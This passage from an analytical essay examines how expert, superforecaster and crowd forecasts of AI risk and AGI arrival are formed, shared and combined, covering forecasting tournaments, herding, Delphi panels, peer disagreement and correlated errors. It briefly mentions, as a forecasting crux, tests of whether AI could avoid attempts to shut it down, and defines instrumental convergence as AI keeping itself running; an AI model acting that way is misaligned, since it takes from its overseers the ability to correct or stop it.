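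The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. On questions about the years after 2030, they also used reciprocal scoring, rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Participants gave these predictions separately from their own forecasts, so they had a reason to learn others' views without having to pretend to share them.

The experts and superforecasters exchanged millions of words and learned a good deal about each other's views, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) calls their convergence "minimal". According to Hadshar, by the end the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

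Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory recommends. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated how much long-term risk others saw.

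The extreme long-term forecasts are weak evidence for this explanation, because anyone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable will also give a high risk for 2100 and a low one for the next few years. The overestimates are harder to explain in another way, because the participants could read each other's arguments and earn money by guessing each other's forecasts correctly.

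Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one said they often waited more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates and had forgotten the subject by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads could handle complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The final figures therefore come from the people who stayed, who may have been easier or harder to persuade than those who left.

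Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed that person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, which made the problem seem solvable, but he thought the person probably had other objections that never came up.

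More time spent discussing when AI would advance might not have brought the forecasters closer together, because much of their disagreement was about what would happen afterwards. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Someone who disagrees with a colleague about what AGI would do has little reason to adopt the colleague's figure after seeing it.

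The groups did not converge, so anyone who uses the forecasts has to choose between them. Clancy used the tournament's figures on engineered viruses to ask whether speeding up science does more good than harm. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the superforecasters are right, faster science is worth the risk unless one places an enormous value on the distant future, but if the experts are right, it may not be.

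### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the tournament's organisers tried again with fewer people and one subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were very worried about AI, and the other 11, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical. For eight weeks they read background material and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk AI poses by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

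| Median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group moved. The discussion's own effect was probably even smaller. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The institute had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, and people chosen for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time, even if nobody has persuaded them.

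Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Nor did the participants expect hard evidence to move them much more. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI could operate on its own, including by avoiding attempts to shut it down. From the participants' answers, the institute calculated that learning the outcome would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Seeing a colleague's percentage is unlikely to remove a disagreement that such a test would leave mostly in place.

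However, both groups thought they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. The institute suspects that this would mostly be informational influence, since people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen something important if they change their minds. Participants expected to move toward the figures of people they trusted, though they had barely moved toward those of their opponents. They were only predicting their own behavior, and people may be poor judges of whom they will follow.

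### Five minutes of reading

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a much shorter intervention. In this survey, 111 AI experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading a randomly assigned passage that took less than five minutes to read. Three passages were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

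The experts were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario and the *Wired* article had similar effects. Field concludes that experts have firm worldviews that they find hard to change.

The experiment is too small to establish this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so it could have detected only a large difference between the passages. The passages also contained arguments and scenarios, not a summary of other experts' views, so the survey cannot show how experts would react to a published median.

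Field's survey casts some doubt on the idea that arguments work mainly on people who have not heard them. The idea fits the Harvard event on AI risk, where the audience members least familiar with the topic changed their estimates most. But in the survey, 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Many of the arguments must have been fairly new to them, yet they hardly changed their views. A short passage may not be enough to change people's minds, or people who choose to attend a talk may be more open to persuasion than working researchers.

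### Whose dates people borrow

In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of two online forums with many readers interested in AI risk whom they deferred to on when AGI will arrive. They could name a first, second and third choice. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the 91 responses.

Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a forecast based on the computing power that advanced AI might need. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any of the rest. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk. Fewer people than Clarke expected named Metaculus or the AI Impacts surveys. When respondents deferred to others, they mostly chose individuals who had explained their reasoning in public over a consensus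 figure.

The survey was open to anyone, so it may not represent even the forums' own users. Some respondents may also have chosen "my own view" because it is a flattering answer. Deference is hard to separate from independent judgment, since someone who spends half an hour putting new numbers into Cotra's model could fairly name either Cotra or themselves.

Clarke ran the survey because of a suspicion described in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022). Many people quote dates for advanced AI, but few seem to have worked them out themselves. If most of the dates trace back to a few people (Clarke used ten as a hypothetical example), the rest of the community may be mistaking repetition for independent support and becoming too confident. The survey results fit this suspicion, because a few names made up so many of the answers, but they can't confirm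 it.

One reader replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI would soon pass a certain milestone, and most could not explain why. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI passed the milestone about a year later, but the people who repeated his forecast had added no evidence to it.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has been unusually open about deferring to a consensus figure. Before the tournament, he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After seeing the results, he lowered it to between 20 and 25%, roughly a third of the way to the experts' 3%. He might have lowered it further if he had seen only the numbers, because McCluskey's description of the forecasters' arguments made them seem less impressive.

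Alexander also describes a compromise, in which people act on what the experts think but still report their own independent impressions, so that others do not count the experts' opinion twice. Clarke's simpler remedy is for people who quote a date to say whose it is.

### Herding and AI models on Metaculus

Metaculus users can see the crowd's forecast, except shortly after a question opens, and can earn points with little effort by entering a similar one. If more of them did this as a question became popular, their forecasts would bunch together.

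Forecasts on settled yes-or-no questions with deadlines less than a year away did not bunch in this way. The middle half of the forecasts spanned an average of about 19 percentage points when two people had answered, 21 points with eight people and 21 with 32. The crowd's median also kept moving, by an average of about 7 points as the number of forecasters rose from 16 to 32.

This is good evidence that herding does not grow with the size of the crowd. It does not rule out a steady share of users copying the median, which would make the range narrower from the start without shrinking it further as the crowd grows. Users enter the current median unusually often, even allowing for their preference for multiples of five, which suggests some copying. The results may not apply to questions about AGI, where users could wait decades for a score and have less reason to work out their own answer.

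Forecasters can now copy forecasts from language models as well as from the crowd. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for forecasts on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. People who copied different models would therefore make many of the same mistakes.

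To see whether this had happened, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the two readings, the crowd's forecasts did tend to move toward the models' forecasts. But a crowd that learns more also moves toward the truth, and the models were often close to it. Spiro therefore estimated the two effects together:

change in crowd forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + 0.023 × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

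The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the crowd was at 40% and the models were at 60%, the last term implies that the crowd moved about half a percentage point toward the models. The margin of error runs from about half a point away from the models to 1.5 points toward them, so the true effect could be zero.

The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Spiro thinks it would have needed about 500 questions. The second reading of the crowd's forecast came only a few months after ChatGPT's release and before the models Spiro tested came out, so nobody could have copied those models' forecasts. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models and had good reason to ignore them. The best AI systems now match or beat human forecasters on ordinary questions, so people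 have a much better reason to follow them than they did in early 2023.

Spiro also found that people and models made similar errors on questions settled before ChatGPT's release. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of an event by an average of 25 percentage points. The models had presumably learned from what people had written. The finding is tentative because it compares only five subject areas, but it shows that two sets of forecasts can look alike even if the human forecasters haven't recently copied the models.

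### Laboratory crowds and the Delphi method

Researchers can test whether seeing other people's estimates helps or harms a crowd's accuracy by asking questions with known answers. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported an experiment in which they paid 144 students in Zurich for accuracy in estimating facts about Switzerland, such as its population density. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's estimates, some saw every estimate and others saw nothing. Those who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but their combined estimate did not become more accurate, so closer agreement was not a sign of greater accuracy.

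In a 2017 online experiment by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, participants made an estimate, saw the average of their contacts' estimates and could then revise their own. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate even though the estimates converged, because people who were further from the truth tended to revise more.

Suppose the right answer is 100. One person says 100 and another says 160, so their average is 130. If the accurate person moves a tenth of the way toward the other, to 106, and the inaccurate person moves halfway, to 130, the new average is 118. If both had moved the same distance toward each other, the average would have stayed at 130.

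In groups where everyone could see one central person, the average instead moved toward that person's estimate, which made the group less accurate if the person was wrong. Clarke's survey suggests that discussion of AGI dates, at least on those forums, is closer to this arrangement, with many readers looking to Cotra and a few others. The favourable result also requires the most accurate people to be the most stubborn. The researchers could check this in the laboratory, but it is unclear for AGI dates because nobody yet knows whose date is right.

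Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to share the information in people's forecasts without the social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, often with some of the reasons people gave. The experts can revise their answers, sometimes over several rounds, and the coordinator publishes the final median.

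Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can defer to a famous name or be embarrassed by changing their mind. The private first round also records what each person thought before seeing the others' answers. But the summary still gives people a number to copy. In some versions, the coordinator asks only those outside the middle half to explain themselves, so people can avoid explaining by moving their answers toward the middle. Asking everyone for reasons would remove that incentive.

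The 2022 tournament resembled a Delphi exercise with much longer discussions. Its participants evidently did not feel pressure to agree, so conformity is unlikely to have distorted its final medians much. When a Delphi panel does converge, readers need the first-round answers as well as the last, because the final spread does not show how far people moved after seeing the median.

### Why parallel shifts do not prove imitation

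Published forecasts often move together. The AI Impacts and Metaculus dates both became much earlier around 2022 and 2023, and the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have since moved closer to the experts.

The groups had all seen ChatGPT and the models that came after it, so their forecasts could have moved together even if none of them had seen the others' forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting models based on trends in computing power have also moved toward earlier dates. Social pressure doesn't directly affect a formula, which suggests that evidence accounts for some of the change. Still, the people who build these models choose the assumptions, and they can see what dates others have published.

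The order in which forecasts change doesn't show whether one influenced another. If a company releases a much better AI model in March, Metaculus users may revise their forecasts the same day, an expert panel in April and respondents to a large survey in the autumn. The survey respondents would seem to be following Metaculus, although both groups were reacting to the new model.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of published forecasts from the effect of news about AI progress. The organisers would ask a panel of experts for private forecasts and give everyone the same briefing on recent progress. They would then randomly split the panel into two groups and show each group a published forecast with a different date. Since both groups would have the same news, any difference between their revised forecasts, beyond chance, would come from the dates they saw.

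The organisers would not need to invent any figures. They could use the dates of about 2040 and 2057 that the two forms of AI Impacts' 2023 question produced for high-level machine intelligence, and show one to each group. If their revised forecasts then differed by an average of 3.4 years, a fifth of the 17-year difference between the dates, the experts would be giving the published figure a weight of about 20%. (The organisers should show everyone both dates afterwards.)

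This would measure how far a figure moves people, but not whether they treat it as information. To test that, the organisers could tell some participants that the forecasters behind the figure had seen only the same briefing. Participants who moved because they thought the forecasters might know more should then move less, while those who were merely copying would have no reason to. A reader commenting on Clarke's 2022 essay proposed a related test, in which people would see a forecast from a specialist, a professor in another field or a member of the public. If the forecast from a member of the public moved people as far as the specialist's, they would probably not be treating it as information.

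The organisers could include some questions that settle within months, to check whether the people who moved became more accurate. Metaculus could run a simpler experiment by hiding the crowd's forecast for longer on a random selection of new questions, to see whether the answers were more varied and the final forecasts any better.

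## What does a consensus figure add to the evidence behind it?

Suppose a reader has followed the benchmark results for years, knows the main arguments on each side, and puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. The reader then learns that LEAP's experts give a median date of 2050, and that someone who held their views would put the chance by 2040 at no more than 40%. Should the reader lower their estimate?

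A panel's median forecast adds evidence only if it contains information that the reader lacks. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will arrive by 2040. Given everything they already know, they can estimate how likely the panel would be to give its median if AGI will arrive by then, and how likely if it will not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the reader's odds by that ratio gives the new odds. If the panel would be equally likely to give that median either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 60%, however eminent the panel.

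### What a panel may know

Panel members may have private information, such as experience of unreleased AI models. But the large panels include few people from the leading companies, and a median gives little weight to what a small minority knows. A reader who wants private information would do better to find the people who have it. Suppose 101 forecasters give dates half a year apart, from 2030 to 2080, so that the median is 2055. Five of those with dates after 2055 then see an unreleased model and change their answers to 2028. The median moves only to the middle of 2052, although each of the five answers moved by more than 27 years.

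Panelists may also judge public evidence better than the reader does. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and a specialist's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock has no use for the sundial. If panelists are better judges, that is a good reason to defer to them, but their record of predicting AI's abilities is mixed at best.

Averaging can help even if no panel member is especially skilled, because individual errors partly cancel. If guesses scatter at random around the truth, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. The average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of a single guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth.

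Finally, a panel can reveal a mistake in the reader's own reasoning. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines a mathematician who has found a sound proof of a famous conjecture. Several colleagues examine it independently, and each declares it unsound. Kelly thinks the mathematician should become less confident, even though the colleagues have no mathematical facts that the mathematician lacks. Their verdicts are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has assessed the evidence.

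A reader who estimates 60%, and finds that most people who studied the same benchmarks estimated less than 40%, has a reason to recheck that estimate. The reason is weaker if the others did not study the benchmarks closely, and few respondents to the AI Impacts survey had thought a great deal about dates.

### When 1,580 forecasters are worth three

The square-root rule assumes that people's errors are independent. AI forecasters read many of the same papers and look at the same charts, so when one of them is wrong, others are often wrong in the same direction.

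Suppose each of n forecasters makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m completely independent forecasters, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Forecasters | Effective number if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
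|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The correlations of 0.1 and 0.3 are the ends of the range Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. At 0.3, the 1,580 people in the latest AI Impacts survey provide little more evidence than ten people with the same correlation. However many people take part, the effective number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/r.

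If a typical forecaster's date is wrong by ten years, the average of 1,580 independent dates would be wrong by about three months. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the average is typically wrong by about 3.2 years, and at 0.3 by about 5.5 years. Nearly all of that error is common to the group, so inviting more people would not remove it.

Nobody can measure r for AGI dates until AGI arrives. The spread of the answers doesn't reveal it either, because a shared error moves everyone's date together and leaves the spread unchanged. Forecasters can therefore disagree by decades and still all be too late. (The formula is also for averages. A median behaves in much the same way, since a shared error moves it just as far.)

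Adding people from a different field helps more than adding more from the same field. Suppose the correlation between any two of the 1,580 researchers is 0.3, as it is between any two of ten people from another field, but the correlation between a researcher and one of the ten is only 0.1. Giving the two groups' averages equal weight raises the effective number from 3.3 to 4.6. Adding another 1,580 researchers instead would leave it at 3.3. For this reason, it makes sense that LEAP gives equal weight to four fields. But the fields' answers are very similar, and if that is because their members rely on the same sources, the gain may be small.

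Kelly argues that if students hold a view because their teacher holds it, their opinions add nothing to the teacher's, even if the teacher is right: "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it, and Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. Kelly's argument also applies to forecast dates for AI if, as Clarke suspects, many of them come from the same few people.

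### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader who knows the evidence and then learns the median forecast can easily count that evidence twice. Suppose the reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will automate AI research by 2030. New benchmark results then appear, and the reader judges them three times as likely if the automation is coming by then as if it is not. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a 43% chance.

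A month later, a panel announces an earlier median only because its members saw the same results. If the reader treats the announcement as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by three again, the probability rises to 69% (odds of 9 to 4) when it should have stayed at 43%.

If the panelists also had some information of their own, the right answer is in between. If that information has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, for instance, the odds should be 9 to 8, or 53%. But a published median does not show how much of the evidence behind it is new to the reader. The reader can at least check what happened between two rounds of a survey. If the median moved soon after a famous model came out, it probably moved because of that model, which the reader has also heard about.

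The date of a survey matters for the same reason. Someone who knows the results of 2026 already has most of the evidence behind AI Impacts' estimate of 2042, plus two years of newer results, so the estimate can add little beyond the researchers' judgment.

Double counting can also happen within a group. In Lewis's example, Adam gives a claim an 80% chance, and Beatrice and Charlie each give it 40%. Their average is 53%. But suppose Beatrice hears Adam's figure first, moves halfway toward it and reports 60%. Charlie, who does not know she has moved, would calculate an average of 60%, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times.

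### Should you split the difference?

Philosophers call this problem peer disagreement, where peers are people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers have not settled the problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the subject "a mere infant" compared with other topics it covers.

The equal weight view holds that people who disagree with a peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Lewis defends a strong version. In one example, Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After hearing all of each other's reasons, Adam puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knows only that they are equally reliable should say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, the outsider's guesses would be more accurate than either person's. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because they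 know everything the outsider knows about their reliability.

Adam might object that this ignores what he knows about the leaves. Lewis answers that Adam already used the leaves to reach his 80%, so adjusting the compromise for them would count them twice. With many peers, a person's own view becomes one vote among many, and Lewis thinks it should count for less than one vote if the others are specialists.

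Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions about it. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, they should both move to 80% and regard this as reasonable, although neither has good reason for a number that high. Kelly prefers a total evidence view, on which both the evidence and the opinions count, with a balance that varies by case. If friends are dividing a restaurant bill and one calculates a share larger than the whole bill, the others don't need to average their answers with that one.

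Kelly also considers a defence of equal weight by the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga argues that if you assumed in every disagreement that your peer was 70% likely to be wrong, you would eventually conclude that you had the better record, without ever checking who was right. Kelly accepts that this rules out automatically giving your own opinion more weight. But he says it doesn't follow that two people must move equally far when one of them has judged the evidence better. He is correct, although the point is of limited practical help, since the person who has judged badly usually feels just as sure.

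For AI forecasts, the two views are closer than they seem. Kelly agrees that the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh almost any evidence, so the dispute is partly about how many of the forecasters count as independent. A reader who thought that 1,580 independent experts had given forecasts should probably defer to them on either view. If the forecasts are equivalent to only three or ten independent opinions, Kelly's view lets the reader give considerable weight to their own knowledge of the evidence, but Lewis's still does not.

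Even on Kelly's view, the evidence alone sometimes settles the question. A reader who knows that AI has already solved a Millennium Prize problem has no reason to move toward the researchers' forecast of about 2054.

Lewis advises believing the specialists when they agree and having little confidence in any answer when they don't, which is also more cautious than believing the median. AI researchers' dates differ by decades, so a modest reader would spread the probability over a wide range of years, with 2042 somewhere near the middle, rather than adopt 2042 as a prediction.

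### Which experts, and expert in what?

Some critics accept deferring to experts in general but deny that AI researchers are the right people to defer to. Being very good at training models does not make a researcher good at predicting what the whole field will do in twenty years, and researchers rarely find out whether such predictions were right.

Kelly compares an opinion to litmus paper. We treat red litmus paper as evidence of an acid because we know that the colour is a reliable sign of one, and an opinion is evidence for the same reason. If it rains on 80% of the days for which a weather forecaster predicts rain, the forecast is good evidence of rain, and we know roughly how good. Weather forecasters can build up such a record because they learn the next day whether they were right. Nobody has one for the arrival of human-level AI, so a reader cannot look up how much weight the researchers'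 dates deserve.

The best reply to people who want to dismiss experts is Lewis's question, "How are you better?" A poor record among specialists does not show that a critic with no record has greater skill, and evidence that specialists are biased is not enough if the critic may share the bias. The researchers still know more about AI than most of their critics, which should help them at least a little.

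This reply works against a reader who rejects the researchers' 2042 and confidently announces 2030, but not against one who rejects it and says that nobody knows. It also doesn't settle who the experts are. Lewis mentions a question from the early 1940s, whether someone would soon build a vastly more powerful explosive. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. An outsider could choose between them only by knowing that the question was really about physics, which already takes some understanding of the subject.

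Forecasting AGI raises the same difficulty, because a reader could defer to AI researchers, company staff, economists or superforecasters. Lewis suggests a compromise in which people work out for themselves how the parts of a question fit together but defer to specialists on each part. Astronomers once agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration that space travel would need, but wrongly thought space travel infeasible because they were not experts on whether a rocket could produce that acceleration. Similarly, a reader could ask AI researchers which abilities are likely to improve and economists how fast companies will adopt them, instead of asking either group for the whole answer.

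### Two numbers from each forecaster

Scott Alexander describes a compromise in which a person keeps two beliefs separate. One is an independent impression, based only on the evidence and arguments. The other is an all-things-considered belief, which also takes account of what others think. According to *independent impression*, an entry in an online forum's wiki, the idea goes back to blog posts from 2008 and revived around 2017, after Katja Grace applied it in several posts. Lewis drew the same distinction independently.

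With two numbers, Beatrice can tell Charlie that her own impression is 40% and that she believes 60% after hearing Adam. Charlie can then average the impressions without counting Adam's twice. Lewis agrees that the impression is usually the more useful number to publish. Keeping two numbers also answers the worry that if everyone deferred to the consensus, nobody would look for evidence that might overturn it. A researcher can pursue an unpopular theory and honestly report that it seems right, while accepting that the majority is more likely to be correct.

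In practice, a forecaster's "independent" impression may contain a good deal of deference to others that the forecaster hasn't noticed. A reader commenting on Clarke's essay about AI dates points out that people who hear a technical argument from someone they admire may think the argument has convinced them, when they are really trusting the person. They may also hear only one side, since someone who believes AGI is near may not mention the reasons for doubt.

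Rewards for accuracy create another obstacle. Forecasters who earn points or prizes for being right should report their all-things-considered belief, because it is usually more accurate. But a group's combined forecast can be worse if everyone does this. Suppose the forecasters' impressions average 2050, which happens to be correct, and last year's published figure was 2040. If they all give equal weight to their impression and the published figure, their new forecasts average 2045, which is five years too early. A panel could avoid the problem by asking forecasters for both their impression and their all-things-considered belief, and rewarding accuracy only on the second.

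Another commenter on Clarke's essay mentions a rule for combining two people's opinions, which is to multiply their odds. The rule shows why independence matters even when people agree. Suppose you and a colleague both started at 50% and, after studying different evidence, both arrived at 70%. Each of you has odds of 7 to 3, so the product is 49 to 9, or about 84%. You should be more confident than either of you was alone because you have two separate reasons for the same belief. If you studied the same evidence in the same way, you should both stay near 70%. The median is 70% in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether the evidence was independent.

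### A figure that everyone can see

A published consensus figure also shows people what others think, which can be useful even if the figure is wrong about AI. An investor may want to know what other investors expect. Universities, employers and governments planning to retrain workers may find it easier to coordinate if they all use the same date.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied the disadvantages of public information. In their model, people want their decisions to suit the real situation but also to match what others decide. Everyone sees a public figure, and each person also has some private information. A more accurate public figure always helps if that private information has no value to society, but it can help or harm if people have independent sources.

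Harm is possible because the public figure is a better guide to other people's decisions than private information is, so people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. Let P be the precision of the public figure (one divided by the variance of its error), Q the precision of each person's private information, and k the share of a person's concern that goes to matching others. The weight that people give the public figure is

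P / [P + (1 − k)Q]

If the consensus figure and a person's private information are equally precise, a person who cares only about the truth gives the figure a weight of 50%. The weight rises to 80% if matching others makes up three-quarters of what the person cares about.

Now suppose the figure is only an eighth as precise as the private information. People who cared only about the truth would give it a weight of one-ninth, but when k is three-quarters, people give it one-third. Their average squared error is then a third higher than if nobody had published the figure. In this model, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so only accuracy matters for society as a whole. The case for publishing is stronger where everyone gains from compatible plans.

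Many readers took the model as an argument against openness. The economist Lars Svensson replied that it supports openness, because more public information does harm only in very special circumstances. If the public figure is as precise as private information, people are always better off with it. In the example where k is three-quarters, it only has to be half as precise for people to benefit.

For most of the public, a survey median is surely more precise than their own knowledge of AI, so publishing it should help them. Harm is more likely among insiders. A researcher with good private evidence may still plan around a published date that deserves little weight, because they also want to work on what funders and colleagues consider timely. Even then, Svensson's argument is a reason to improve the figure rather than hide it. Recording people's independent impressions would also preserve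 some of the information that the public figure might otherwise displace.

### Finding out where people disagree

The spread of forecasts can be more useful than the median if the questions show what people disagree about. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to show this. It is the survey whose growth forecasts Klement on Investing summarised. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers had contacted 4,866 experts, so only about 2.5% of them are in the final sample.

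Participants forecast the American economy overall, and then under three scenarios, much like LEAP's, of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts of annual economic growth, averaged over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
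| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' overall forecasts for 2030 are almost identical, but the groups differ much more about what rapid progress would do by 2050. Someone who saw only the 2030 forecasts would miss this disagreement.

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will advance or about what a given advance would do to the economy. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts.

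| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Labor force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome at a given pace | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

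Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about the answer, not from disagreement between economists. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the effects of AI rather than its pace. On this evidence, another benchmark result would do little to bring economists into agreement. Evidence about how quickly companies adopt AI, and whether new jobs replace the old ones, would do more.

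Economists disagree about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. The growth forecasts of an economist at 6.7% and another at 20% would differ by about 0.13 points. If both thought rapid progress would add ten points, their forecasts would differ by 1.3. The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that the effects will be moderate, which some people in the AI industry dispute. Cunningham could still be right about the disagreement between those people and economists.

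The method also has weaknesses. The researchers had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios for the calculation, so disagreement about which of the two is likelier counts as disagreement about economic effects. This probably matters little for growth in 2030, since the economists' medians for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Judging by the spread of their probabilities, it would account for perhaps one or two of the 16.1 percentage points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also imagine different abilities when they read the same scenario, but they think the effect is small because the written explanations show a broadly similar understanding. They also suggest that participants may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

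The survey found a third kind of disagreement, about what governments should do. Economists and the public gave similar forecasts for growth and employment, but 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Accepting the same forecast would probably not have settled that disagreement.
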